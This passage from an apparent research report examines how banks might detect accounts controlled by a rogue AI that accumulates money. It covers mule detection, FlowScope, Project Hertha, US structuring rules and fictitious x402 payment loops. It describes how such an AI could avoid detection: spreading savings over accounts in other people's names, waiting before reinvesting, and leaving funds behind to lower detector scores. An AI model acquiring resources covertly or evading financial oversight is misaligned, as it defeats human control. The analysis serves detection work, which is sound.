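Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, measured this speed with data from Lloyds Bank, which also funded the research. The data covered £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28% of the money these accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. A one-hour window would therefore give a pass-through ratio of about 0.53, and a one-day window more than 0.85. The data included only mules that one bank had already identified, possibly in part because they moved money fast, so it may underrepresent slower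 mules. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, so a bank can't confine the test to new customers.

Speed alone is still not enough to identify a mule. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector at the Singapore bank OCBC that combines 280 features, including pass-through amounts and the ratio of incoming to outgoing money over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules, which set thresholds on single features. But the three most influential features were the customer's age, the number of accounts they had, and how recently they had opened an account. If an AI bought or borrowed an account, the recorded age would still be the holder's, so the detector's results show little about how well speed alone would identify the AI.

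*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) uses records of 94,063 labelled accounts from Indian banks, 2.6% of them confirmed mules. Mules had a median of 1,196 transactions, compared with 1,987 for other customers, so treating a high transaction count as a sign of a mule would be misleading. The best model using summaries of each account's own activity found 222 of the 373 mules in the test set. A model that also followed links to other accounts, through shared payees and addresses, found 337. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other accounts, which is low for a population with this many mules, but if only 100 accounts in a million were the target, only one alarm in 56 would be real at the same error rates.

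### FlowScope: money that crosses several accounts

A controller can make each account's ratio less conspicuous by splitting the money among several. FlowScope, a method that Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *FlowScope*, developed for banks, therefore scores a whole group of accounts. The group has sources outside the bank, middle accounts inside it, and destinations outside. For each middle account, f is the smaller of the money in and the money out, and q is the larger. The score of a group S is

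g(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ [f − λ(q − f)]

The sum covers the middle accounts, while |S| counts every account in the group. The term q − f penalizes money that stays behind or comes from elsewhere, and the tests set its weight, λ, to 4. A middle account that receives $10,000 and forwards $9,800 adds 9,800 − 4 × 200, or 9,000, to the sum. One that forwards only $8,000 adds nothing. A launderer can therefore avoid adding to the score by leaving a fifth of the money in each middle account, but loses access to that money if the bank then freezes the accounts.

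FlowScope searches for the best-scoring group much as FRAUDAR does, by removing accounts one at a time. For longer chains, it copies the bank's accounts into several layers and repeats the search for each number of layers.

Li and colleagues tested FlowScope on one week of transfers from an unnamed bank in 2017. The data included a labelled laundering group with four sources, 12 middle accounts and two destinations. One middle account received about 452 million yuan and sent almost all of it on. FlowScope was the only method tested that identified exactly the accounts in the group.

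The researchers also planted artificial laundering groups in the data. For a group with seven sources, five middle accounts and three destinations, FlowScope reached an F measure of 0.9 once the group had moved $76 million, while the best competitor needed $122 million. The score rewards middle accounts that send out what they receive, as the planted ones did, so these tests favour FlowScope somewhat. An AI moving a few thousand dollars a month would be far below these amounts.

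FlowScope adds up the transfers between each pair of accounts, so it does not measure dwell time or check that money arrived before it left. It also looks for routes of only one length at a time. A later paper, *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (2023), shows two real cases in which money took routes of different lengths. FlowScope would have split each case into pieces, some too small to raise an alarm.

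### Project Hertha

Unlike a single bank, the operator of a payment system sees transfers between all its member banks, but it knows less about the customers. In 2025, *Project Hertha*, run jointly by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether operators could help banks find criminal accounts.

The data was synthetic, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over a year, modelled on UK payments. It included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice, and two of the types involved rapid movement of funds. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39%. When banks used the payment system's risk scores in their own models, they found 49%, a relative gain of 12%. About 1% of the accounts were illicit,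 so if a model flags 1% of accounts and finds half of the illicit ones, about half of the accounts it flags are legitimate.

The results for unfamiliar schemes are more relevant to a rogue AI, since there are no labelled examples of its accounts. The team trained models on seven types of scheme and tested them on the other three. Banks found 33% of the accounts in the new schemes on their own, and 41% with the payment system's help. On the payment system's data, models that learned without labels, by looking for unusual accounts, found only 6% of all illicit accounts, compared with 39% for models trained on past cases.

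A bank might therefore do better to start with a mule detector than to search for any unusual activity. However, people designed even the unfamiliar money laundering schemes, and an AI that saved its earnings might have little in common with them. The data also included no business accounts, so Project Hertha did not test whether its models could distinguish launderers from payroll firms or marketplaces.

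### Two accounts with the same ratio

Two customers each receive $10,000. Within an hour, one forwards $9,800 to strangers, and the other moves $9,800 into their own brokerage account. Both have a pass-through ratio of 0.98 and almost the same dwell time, but the first customer has $200 left, while the second still has the full $10,000. Relaying and reinvestment differ here only in who owns the destination account.

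A bank may not know who owns the account receiving a transfer. Some transfers to brokers go to an account that pools many clients' money, so the bank sees the broker's name but not the client's. Even when the receiving account is in the customer's name, someone else may control it. A criminal who controls a mule's bank account may open a brokerage or cryptocurrency account in the mule's name and withdraw the money from there.

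An AI would make ownership even harder to interpret. If it spread its savings over accounts in several people's names, a transfer between two of them would look like a payment to a stranger, even though the AI controlled both accounts. A mule detector might wrongly flag those transfers as laundering. If all the accounts were in one name, the same transfers would look like ordinary investing.

### What an accumulating AI might look like

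There is no confirmed case of an AI building up savings for itself, so any description of such an AI's accounts is inference. An AI that wanted resources for later would probably save and invest most of its income and spend the rest on what it needs to operate, such as servers, data and access to other AI models, with little personal consumption.

If such an AI earned $5,000 a month, paid $1,500 for servers and invested the remaining $3,500 at once, its bank account would be nearly empty most of the time. Turnover would be very high, as in a mule's account. But after a year the AI would have put away $42,000, before any return on its investments, while a mule would have kept only a commission. A fast-moving bank account and growing assets elsewhere would together distinguish the AI from a mule, but not from a small software company that pays its cloud bills and saves its profits.

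The AI could also avoid rapid reinvestment, since leaving each month's $3,500 in the bank for two weeks would cost it only about $5 at 4% interest. A mule who waited that long could lose everything to a freeze, but an AI with lawful income has no such deadline. Speed is therefore a better marker of stolen money than of machine control. The AI can't as easily stop accumulating money, because that is the purpose of the account, but banks have no reason to treat saving as suspicious.

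### Honest accounts that move money fast

Many legitimate arrangements move money out of an account quickly. In a cash sweep, a company's bank moves everything above a set balance into an investment fund each night. A payroll processor collects wages from employers and pays them to staff, and a marketplace forwards buyers' money to sellers, minus a fee. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes how AI agents could take over a company's treasury work, including paying suppliers, investing idle balances and moving funds between platforms at any hour.

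| Account | Where the money goes | Whose money it is afterward | Records that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money mule | Other accounts, card spending, cash | Someone else's | Usually none that fit |
| Cash sweep | An investment fund | The customer's | Sweep agreement |
| Automated savings | A savings account | The customer's | The customer's instruction |
| Payroll processor | Clients' employees | The employees' | Contracts and payroll files |
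| Marketplace | Sellers | The sellers' | Orders and seller accounts |
| Agent-run treasury | Suppliers, funds, other platforms | Partly the company's | The agent's mandate and invoices |
| Accumulating AI (inferred) | Investments and server bills | Under the AI's control, in someone's name | Unknown |

FlowScope's score separates some of these from laundering. If a payroll processor receives $1 million from one employer and pays 400 employees, the group has 402 accounts and scores about 2,500. The same $1 million passing through a laundering group of 18 accounts, with 12 in the middle, scores about 56,000. But if a company receives $1 million from one client and sweeps it into one fund, the group has three accounts and scores about 333,000. The cash sweep looks the most suspicious of the three, so a bank would have to exclude known sweeps before the search.

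### Whether authorised agents make velocity useless

Some in the fraud industry expect AI agents to make such measures worthless. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* argues that their use "kills velocity as a signal" because hundreds of transactions in a few seconds, which used to indicate fraud since no human could make them, can now come from an authorised agent.

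FICO sells fraud detection software, and its article includes no test of the claim. FICO also says that no baseline for normal agent behaviour exists yet. If so, nobody knows how often customers' agents make payments this fast. FICO uses "velocity" to mean the number of payments in a given time. An agent that places 200 small orders in a minute has high velocity, but if the orders use only 5% of the owner's monthly pay, the pass-through ratio stays low. A mule who forwards one large deposit in a single transfer has low velocity and a high ratio.

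A marker can lose much of its value and still be useful. Suppose bursts of payments occur in 40% of mule accounts and 0.5% of others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80. If one customer in ten then adopts an agent, and half of those agents produce such bursts, the share of other accounts with bursts rises to about 5.5% and the ratio falls to about 7. As with lockstep behaviour, comparing agent users with one another would recover some of the lost value. FICO itself proposes software that learns each customer's pattern from the sequence of their past activity.

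Comparing an account's activity with its stated purpose is less sensitive to agents, which may change how fast a customer pays but not how much they earn. The FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), a review by the UK's financial regulator, lists rapid turnover and similar amounts in and out among the common traits of mule accounts. It also found that some firms did not ask new customers about their salary or business turnover, and so risked more false alarms. If a customer has declared a salary of $3,000 a month, an assistant that moves part of it into savings doesn't change the total coming in. If the account receives $30,000 from a dozen strangers in one week and forwards it, the customer should be asked to explain it, although the same inflow would be normal for a marketplace.

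Stated purposes go out of date, particularly in the older accounts that mules often use. OCBC's detector partly compensates by comparing an account's last seven days with its last 180, so it can detect when a quiet account suddenly becomes busy. Comparing activity with the stated purpose or with past activity doesn't help much if an AI has run the account from the start and gave a plausible purpose for it. Whether or not the freelancer exists, a bank would expect an account opened for "freelance translation and investment" to receive payments from clients, pay for software and send the rest to a broker.

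## Comparing small coordinated deposits with structuring

Small deposits coordinated across many accounts are one suspected marker of a rogue AI. Banks already look for a similar pattern called structuring, where people split cash transactions to avoid a legally required report. Whether a bank can reuse its structuring tests on AI-controlled accounts depends on how alike the two patterns are. Suppose two accounts each receive $76,000 over two months. One gets eight cash deposits of $9,500, a textbook sign of structuring. The other gets 2,000 electronic payments of $38 and looks like a small online shop.

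### Structuring in US law

US banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The currency transaction report (CTR) goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and doesn't accuse the customer of anything. eCFR's *Aggregation*, a section of the federal regulations, sets the rule for adding up transactions. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, and the bank knows that both deposits are for the same customer, it must treat them as one deposit of $11,000. Deposits made on Saturday count toward Monday's total. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, also requires banks to combine transactions from all their branches.

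Congress banned structuring in 1986. The ban, section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, applies only to someone who acts "for the purpose of evading" a reporting or recordkeeping requirement. It also covers attempts and helping someone else structure transactions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

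The definition of structuring in the regulations (eCFR) covers any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days, even if the deposits don't exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. But it covers only cash that physically changes hands, not cheques or electronic transfers. The statute also bans splitting transactions to evade certain recordkeeping rules. Banks must keep extra records of transfers of $3,000 or more, so a person who split a large electronic transfer to avoid those records might also break the law.

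The ledger doesn't record a customer's purpose. Eight deposits of $9,500 could be a restaurant's weekly takings, or they could come from someone who sold a boat for $76,000 in cash, learned about the report from a teller, and split the money to avoid it. The boat seller has probably committed a crime, even though the sale was legal. To tell the two apart, a bank needs to know the customer's business, where the cash came from, and what the customer told the teller.

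In October 2025, FinCEN and four other US regulators clarified that a series of transactions near $10,000 is not enough on its own to require a bank to file a suspicious activity report, or SAR (FinCEN, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, 2025). A bank must file one if the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a CTR. The clarification did not change the law, so banks that reported customers only for being close to the threshold had been doing more than the law required.

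The threshold dates from 1972 and was still $10,000 in mid-August 2026. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) describes calls in July to raise the threshold. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

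Some areas have lower thresholds. According to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026), certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions starting at $1,000. Such local orders face legal challenges, and a federal appeals court kept one on hold (The Identity Project, *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order*, 2026). An analyst therefore must know which threshold applied at the time and place of each transaction before testing whether customers stayed below it.

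### Measuring bunching

Bunching is an excess of transactions just below a threshold. To measure it, an analyst estimates how many transactions there would be if the threshold didn't exist, using amounts far enough away that it shouldn't affect them. The calculation assumes that the number of transactions would otherwise change smoothly with their size:

bunching = (observed − expected) / expected

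Suppose a bank sorts a year's cash deposits into $500 bands and finds that each band usually holds 10% fewer deposits than the one below it. There are 1,000 deposits from $8,000 to $8,500, so the band that ends at $10,000, three steps up, should hold 729. If it holds 1,100, the excess is 371 and the bunching is 0.51 (371/729). A count of 729 typically varies by about 27, its square root, so chance is very unlikely to explain the excess.

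But a preference for round sums could explain much of the excess. A deposit of exactly $10,000 requires no report and falls in the same band as one of $9,900. The analyst can check by repeating the calculation at round amounts that are not reporting thresholds, such as $8,000 and $15,000. If the bands ending at those amounts have a 40% excess, the threshold may explain only about 11 of the 51 percentage points.

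Bunching also doesn't show which customers are avoiding the report. Even if the threshold explained all of the excess, it would account for only 371 of the 1,100 deposits, so a bank that accused everybody in the band would be wrong about two thirds of the time.

Bunching can occur in electronic payments too if a rule depends on their size. For *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, Nershi (2024) collected transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges to study a rule that required checks on customers who exchanged more than 1,000 dollars or euros' worth of cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The published version, *How strong are international standards in practice* (2025), concludes that customers adjusted the size of their transactions to avoid the checks. This is evidence that the customers knew about the threshold, but both people and programs can adjust transactions to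 avoid one.

The US threshold is published, but the large Danish bank studied in *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) keeps its alert thresholds secret. ("Smurfing" is another name for structuring.) Transactions bunched below a secret threshold would suggest that somebody had leaked it. The researchers found no bunching, and the distribution of transactions did not change when the bank moved its threshold. They tested for a change with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

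In simulations, the method could detect smurfing when it affected as little as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions, or 1,000 to 5,000 in a bank with a million transactions. The eight deposits of $9,500 would be far too few for a bank-wide test to detect, so banks also need rules for single accounts.

### Branches, depositors and senders

Rules for single accounts combine the size of deposits with where and how often customers make them. Screening programs can easily pick up frequent deposits in several places, according to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024). In a case described by the Lincoln Daily News, two brothers and their associates deposited more than $600,000 in cash at branches in New York, Miami and Las Vegas in 2011. They kept each transaction to $10,000 or less, so they must have made more than 60 deposits. The brothers pleaded guilty. A restaurant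 might make 60 similar deposits in a year, but it would have little reason to make them in three distant cities.

A bank can also look for the same person paying cash into several accounts, or for many people paying into one. How well this works depends on whether the bank records who brings in the cash. GAO found that some banks record this for every cash transaction and one large bank does so starting at $500, but three other large banks don't collect it for transactions below $10,000. At those three, a rule for flagging repeat depositors would miss most of the relevant deposits.

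For transfers between accounts, the bank can count how many senders pay into one account. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes two typical patterns. In "scatter-gather", money passes through several mules' accounts to a single destination. In "gather-scatter", one account or a few collect money from many others and then send it to many destinations. Honest businesses also produce these patterns. For example, a marketplace produces gather-scatter when it collects from buyers and pays sellers.

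### False alarms from cash businesses

Banks, casinos and other financial institutions filed more than 500,000 structuring SARs in 2023, according to GAO, and 20.9 million CTRs in the 2023 fiscal year. Neither figure shows how many of the customers had done anything wrong, but GAO's data gives an idea of how many honest customers are likely to be near the $10,000 threshold. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of that year's CTRs, so about 13.6 million reports covered totals between $10,000 and $20,000, an average of 1.4 million for each $1,000 band. If smaller totals are more common than larger ones, at least 1.4 million daily totals also fell between $9,000 and $10,000. A rule that flagged them all would produce far more alarms than there were structuring SARs.

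Businesses appear in about 60% of CTRs, and grocery stores and petrol stations are among the common types. A shop can have good reasons to make similar deposits repeatedly. If its insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash, for example, the manager may go to the bank whenever the safe holds about $9,500. All of the shop's deposits would then fall just below the threshold, and a test that treated them as independent would wrongly put the probability of that pattern near zero.

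Banks may exempt only a narrow set of customers from CTRs. The roughly 6,000 companies on the major stock exchanges qualify, but the CTRs for 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. An unlisted business can qualify only if no more than half of its revenue comes from certain activities, such as money transfers, gambling or car sales. Several banks told GAO that filing the reports is easier than checking this. Officials at three law enforcement agencies, including the tax authority's criminal investigators, favoured exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants.

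Some structuring alarms are legally correct but don't help find criminals. Many bank representatives told GAO that customers who are uncomfortable giving personal information sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up. Breaking it up may be structuring even if the customer only wants privacy, and the bank then has to file a SAR. Alarms also miss some criminals who use cash businesses, because someone who mixes illegal cash with a restaurant's takings may not need to structure it.

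### What the AI would have in common with structuring

The 2,000 payments of $38 could be for sales by a person's shop or by an AI that sells translations. Suppose the AI spreads its sales over 100 accounts, so that each receives 20 payments. It then moves the $760 from each account into a single collecting account, which receives $76,000, the same total as if all the customers had paid into it directly.

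| | Cash account | Online shop | AI's collecting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming payments | 8 of $9,500 | 2,000 of $38 | 100 of $760 |
| Form | Cash | Electronic | Electronic |
| Just below the CTR threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Number of payers | Often one | Up to 2,000 | 100 accounts, one controller |
| Why the amounts repeat | Takings, or a wish to avoid a CTR | The price | The price and equal division of sales |
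| Structuring under the regulations | If the purpose is to avoid a CTR | No | No |

All three accounts receive the same total in repeated, equal amounts, so a test based only on regular amounts would group them together. Structuring is a plausible explanation for the cash account because its deposits, unlike those in the other two, are in cash and close to a threshold.

The AI's electronic transfers don't fit the regulations' definition of structuring because they involve no cash. An AI also isn't a "person" under the regulations, a term that covers individuals, companies and other entities the law recognises. To deposit cash, an AI would need people to carry it to the bank, and those people could be guilty of structuring if they knowingly helped to avoid a report. The bank may still have to file a SAR on the transfers if it suspects another crime, such as fraud.

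Recordkeeping rules for electronic transfers would not cover these payments either, because the threshold is $3,000. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had planned to lower it to $250 for some cross-border transfers but withdrew the plan in November 2026 (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). The AI's $760 transfers would have exceeded the lower threshold if they crossed a border, but the shop's $38 payments would not have.

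Bunching tests would find nothing in the AI's payments, because the amounts come from a price and a number of sales, and neither $38 nor $760 is just below the CTR threshold. An AI might produce bunching if it tried to avoid a size-based check like the one Nershi studied, but then it would look the same as a person avoiding that check. Money does flow from many accounts into the AI's collecting account, as in some structuring schemes, but this resemblance is superficial because online shops also have many payers.

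Flagging accounts by the number of payers alone would therefore cause many false alarms among online sellers. GAO's figures cover only cash, so they don't show how many there would be. Suppose a bank has 5,000 accounts that receive payments from at least 100 payers a month, and ten of them collect money for an AI. If the bank flags all 5,000, only one alarm in 500 is real.

A better test is what share of each payer's money goes to the account. A shopper who spends $2,000 a month and makes one $38 purchase sends the shop 1.9% of that spending. The AI's 100 accounts each send everything they receive to the collecting account. If this test catches nine of the ten AI accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others, about one in 12 flagged accounts is AI-controlled.

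The bank can calculate these shares only for payers who are also its customers. If it holds 10 of the AI's 100 accounts, it can see that all 10 send all their money to one place, which would be very unusual for a shop's customers. Some businesses show the same pattern, however. For example, a retail chain may have an account for each shop and move all the takings to head office. The bank would need the company's ownership records to explain the pattern.

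## Testing the markers where most payers are software

In most of the examples so far, a few AI-run accounts are mixed in with many customers who pay by hand. On x402, which software uses to buy online services, most payers are programs, and a public blockchain records their payments. This makes x402 the closest thing available to a test of how well the markers work when automation is common. In July 2026, Ling and colleagues published a study of x402 covering nearly half a million payers.

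### How an x402 payment works

A program asks a server for something, such as a page of market data. The server replies with web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The program signs an authorisation for that amount and sends its request again. The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee (gas). Coinbase's *How it works* describes a sequence in which the server does the requested work after the check and before the transfer. Almost all payments are in USDC, a stablecoin, or cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, in this case one dollar.

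The payer is the wallet that signs, and the recipient is the seller's wallet. But the facilitator submits the transaction, so the blockchain lists the facilitator's wallet as the sender. An analyst who mistook the sender for the customer would attribute every payment in the study to just 129 wallets. One operator may also control many payers and recipients, and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a wallet.

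According to the documentation of Circle, the company that issues USDC, the buyer can be an app operated by a person, an AI agent, or any other program that makes web requests.

### What the study counted

The data comes from Base, a blockchain built by the crypto company Coinbase, and covers the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. In that time, 491,587 payers made 136.7 million payments to 116,781 recipients. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

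Even this count required a judgement, because the web request that makes a payment "x402" never reaches the blockchain. The ledger shows only an authorised USDC transfer, which other businesses also use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats the number of such transfers as an upper limit on x402 payments. Ling and colleagues narrowed the count by keeping only transfers submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. This removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the $772 million transferred.

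In *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), the blockchain data company Bitquery counted all transfers of this type on five blockchains in August 2026, without using a list of facilitators to filter them. About 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains, a service unrelated to shopping agents.

### Why older fraud criteria lose force

Researchers developed the usual tests for fake activity on crypto exchanges, digital collectibles markets and token giveaways, where cheats behave differently from honest human users. On x402, honest customers are also bots, and Ling and colleagues argue that most of the tests don't work there for that reason.

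Automation and regular timing are the markers that most clearly stop working when most payers are software. An agent that buys a share price quote every minute makes 1,440 payments a day at equal intervals, with no pause at night. It fails every timing test described so far, though its owner may be a legitimate customer such as a pension fund. Exact intervals kept up for months remain weak evidence of a script that serves no customer, since real demand usually varies but a legitimate agent on a timer produces the same pattern.

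Payment amounts are no more reliable as a marker. If a service charges $0.001 per request, an honest customer may make 10,000 identical payments. A lack of round numbers pointed to fake trades on crypto exchanges, but many round numbers on x402 may only reflect the price list.

Shared funding, often one of the strongest signs that wallets belong together, also becomes ambiguous. Some companies hold wallets for their customers' agents and fund them all from one treasury, which looks the same on the ledger as an operator funding many fake customers. Dealing with a single counterparty, another common warning sign, is expected of an agent that needs only one data service. Tests that rely on bids and price spreads have nothing to measure, because most settlements are plain transfers.

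The two kinds of activity still differ in whether the money ever reaches somebody else. A facilitator passes the payer's money to the seller and never returns it. If a seller's takings then go back to the wallet that funded its customers, somebody has deliberately added a transfer that ordinary shopping doesn't need. This is value closure, in which money circulates among one controller's accounts without reaching an outside party.

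### Grouping wallets by their funding

To measure closure, the study maps three kinds of transfer: funding, which puts money into a payer's wallet; settlements, which pay a recipient; and sweeps, which empty the recipient's wallet. It then clusters the wallets, mainly by tracing each large recipient's payers back to whoever funded them.

A shared funder places wallets in the same cluster only if it sends money almost exclusively to one group of payers and their recipient. This rule keeps a large exchange, which funds wallets all over the blockchain, from linking all its customers into one cluster. Wallets can also join a cluster if their addresses end in the same improbable pattern, which suggests that somebody generated them as a batch. Two random addresses have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of sharing their last six characters. Half a million payers form so many pairs that thousands would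 match by chance, but a batch of ten wallets with the same ending would not occur by chance.

The market looks more concentrated when wallets are grouped by operator. It takes the 112 busiest wallets to reach half of all settlements, but only the three busiest operators.

The method can miss links between wallets. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) notes that coordinated wallets may look unconnected if their money arrives through exchanges or other intermediaries. The method can also pick up false links. Bitquery traced twenty wallets that submitted nine out of ten of the transfers it counted on Base, and found that one wallet had funded them all in nearly equal instalments. Almost every other apparent funder was a decoy, because scammers had created counterfeit stablecoins and sent them to the wallets from addresses that resembled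 real ones. An analyst therefore has to check which token moved and compare whole addresses.

### Three tiers of settlements

Ling and colleagues put each settlement in one of three tiers.

| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
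| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has none | 15.02% | 29.09% |

In nearly all the fictitious settlements, a wallet pays itself. Three wallets made 27.1 million such payments in a November 2025 campaign, then all stopped within the same two seconds. The rest of the tier consists of four clusters whose recipients took in a total of $779,489 and sent none of it outside the clusters.

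The three wallets also show the weakness of funding links. Their first money came from the exchanges Binance and Gate, which the clustering rule deliberately ignores. The study caught them only because they paid themselves. If they had paid one another in a circle, their funding would not have connected them.

The internal tier is harder to interpret. It could contain fake customers, or a company that holds wallets for real customers and records their purchases as transfers between those wallets. Ling and colleagues compare this with the internal ledger of a payment processor such as Stripe, whose entries nobody counts as separate sales. They therefore call only the fictitious tier "manufactured" and do not claim that one party controls each internal cluster.

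The clusters behind the internal tier are reasonably well supported. Three of them account for 80% of the tier's settlements, and each of these has at least two independent signs of a connection. Excluding the clusters that rest on shared funding alone would reduce the combined share of the fictitious and internal tiers from 84.98% of settlements to 72.38%.

How much of the market is genuine is very uncertain. The genuine part is at most $20.3 million, or 46% of the value, because the rest is fictitious. But only $187,861 of the unattributed money can be shown to have reached a service in the main public catalogue. Some of the difference between these figures may have gone to private services that don't advertise.

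### The lnpay loop

The cluster around an operator called lnpay produced 23% of all settlements. A funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets identical starting amounts of $40 or $50. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main wallet, averaging 1.3 cents, and none to an outside seller. The main wallet received $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funder:

share returned = 408,848 / 415,765 = 98.34%

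If the $10,000 was the only outside money, the average dollar went round the loop about 42 times. The paying wallets also received $1.26 million in x402 payments, of which only $314 came from outside the group.

Because $6,917 left the loop, the study classifies it as internal instead of fictitious. That is cautious, but it means an operator can avoid the strictest label by spending very little. The study also divides a cluster's settlements by the number that end outside it, a measure that one small outside payment can't overturn. An ordinary customer who pays only other people's services has a ratio of 1. Another large operator, t54, made 29.5 million settlements, of which 272,779 reached outsiders, so its ratio is about 108. For a third, ainalyst, the ratio is about 7,800.

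An analyst would need lnpay's customer records before concluding that it was faking demand. It advertises a payment gateway, and real customers could have paid it by another route while their agents' wallets passed the same few dollars around. In that case, the 31.6 million settlements would reflect real use, though not payments between independent parties.

Fake activity was certainly cheap, since gas for all 136.7 million settlements cost roughly $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid it. It could also raise a service's position in a public index that ranks services by their number of completed payments. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for settlements, and the daily count dropped by about 684,000. Some operators were shutting down their wallets in the same month, so the study's data can't show how much of the decline the fee caused.

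Stablecoin Insider's *How to Price an x402 API in USDC* (2026) lists the fee as a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first 1,000. At that rate, lnpay's payments would have cost about $31,600, over four times the amount that left the loop. That is still a low price for a record of 31 million sales, so a bank or marketplace should give almost no weight to the length of a new business's transaction history unless the money came from independent customers.

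### Daily rhythm among programs

The test for closure did not use timing, so timing offers a separate check on the tiers. Ling and colleagues computed the hour-of-day amplitude, which ranges from 0 for flat activity to a maximum of 2, for every payer with at least 50 settlements. They compared payers in the fictitious tier and the internal clusters with customers of advertised services that had no link to a known operator. They also measured how long each group's payers stayed active.

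| | Fictitious | Internal clusters | Advertised services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median hour-of-day amplitude | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| AUC against advertised services | 0.85 | 0.78 | n/a |
| Active on one day only | 2.13% | 2.09% | 6.08% |
| Active past four weeks, of those active past one | 94% | 80% | 59% |
| Median time from first to last payment (days) | 220 | 48 | 16 |

The AUC is lower for the internal clusters because 7.4% of their payers have an amplitude above 1.5. Some of those wallets may serve people, who are awake for only part of the day.

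The amplitude of 0.79 is just below the 0.83 expected for a person who pays evenly through 16 waking hours, even though these customers pay through a protocol built for software. If the figure is right, it fits the earlier point that a program working for people is active during the same hours as its users.

The size of the gap is open to doubt, however, because the study required 50 settlements but set no minimum number of days, and customers of advertised services were often short-lived. Suppose a developer tests a script in three sessions at random hours, making 20 payments within a few minutes each time. The 60 payments pass the filter, but they amount to only three independent times of day. Three random times have an average amplitude of about 1.05, compared with a noise floor of 0.23 for 60 independent payments, so this script would typically look more human than the median customer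 in the study.

The fictitious payers, with a median span of 220 days, had far more time for such accidents to average out. Part of the difference in amplitude could therefore come from how long the wallets lasted. An analyst could check this by comparing only payers active on, say, at least 30 days, or by counting each session as one event. The very flat activity of the large operators does not depend on this correction. The main lnpay wallet had an amplitude of 0.01 over 31.6 million payments, which random noise can't explain.

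The comparison group has another weakness. The 25,163 services that the catalogue listed on Base shared just 811 recipients, and only 624 of those had ever received a payment. The median among the 624 was $3.96 in total earnings. Some of the customers behind the 0.79 were probably developers testing their own services from wallets that the clustering failed to link to them.

### Why one-day wallets are not a sign of bots

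On x402, payers in the fictitious and internal groups were less likely than other payers to be active for only one day. This contradicts a popular rule that a wallet abandoned after a day belongs to a bot, because an operator can create new ones for free. About 2% of payers in those groups were active on a single day, compared with 6% of advertised services' customers and 73% of all payers. One-day use therefore lowers the odds that a payer is fictitious rather than a customer of an advertised service, with a likelihood ratio of 2.13/6.08, or 0.35.

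Operators had little reason to throw wallets away, because a wallet can keep paying for months once somebody has funded it and connected it to a recipient. Many of the one-day wallets may have belonged to people who tried x402 once. The number of active payers peaked at 175,234 in October 2025, when a project called PING let people create tokens by making an x402 payment, and fell to 14,581 by January.

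The study uses survival curves, which show the share of payers still active after a given time. The curve for fictitious payers is nearly flat after the first week, while the curve for customers of advertised services declines steadily as customers leave. Accounts that AIs ran for their own long-term purposes might also produce a flat curve, but so would company payroll accounts.

How much a wallet is used probably explains some of this difference. lnpay's wallets averaged about 94,000 payments each, far more than someone trying out a service would make. Bitquery found a similar effect among sellers on Base. Of those that received fewer than ten payments in July 2026, 4.6% received any in August, compared with 96.8% of those that received at least 1,000. An analyst should compare wallets that are about equally busy before treating long life as a marker of machine control.

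### A model for the remaining payers

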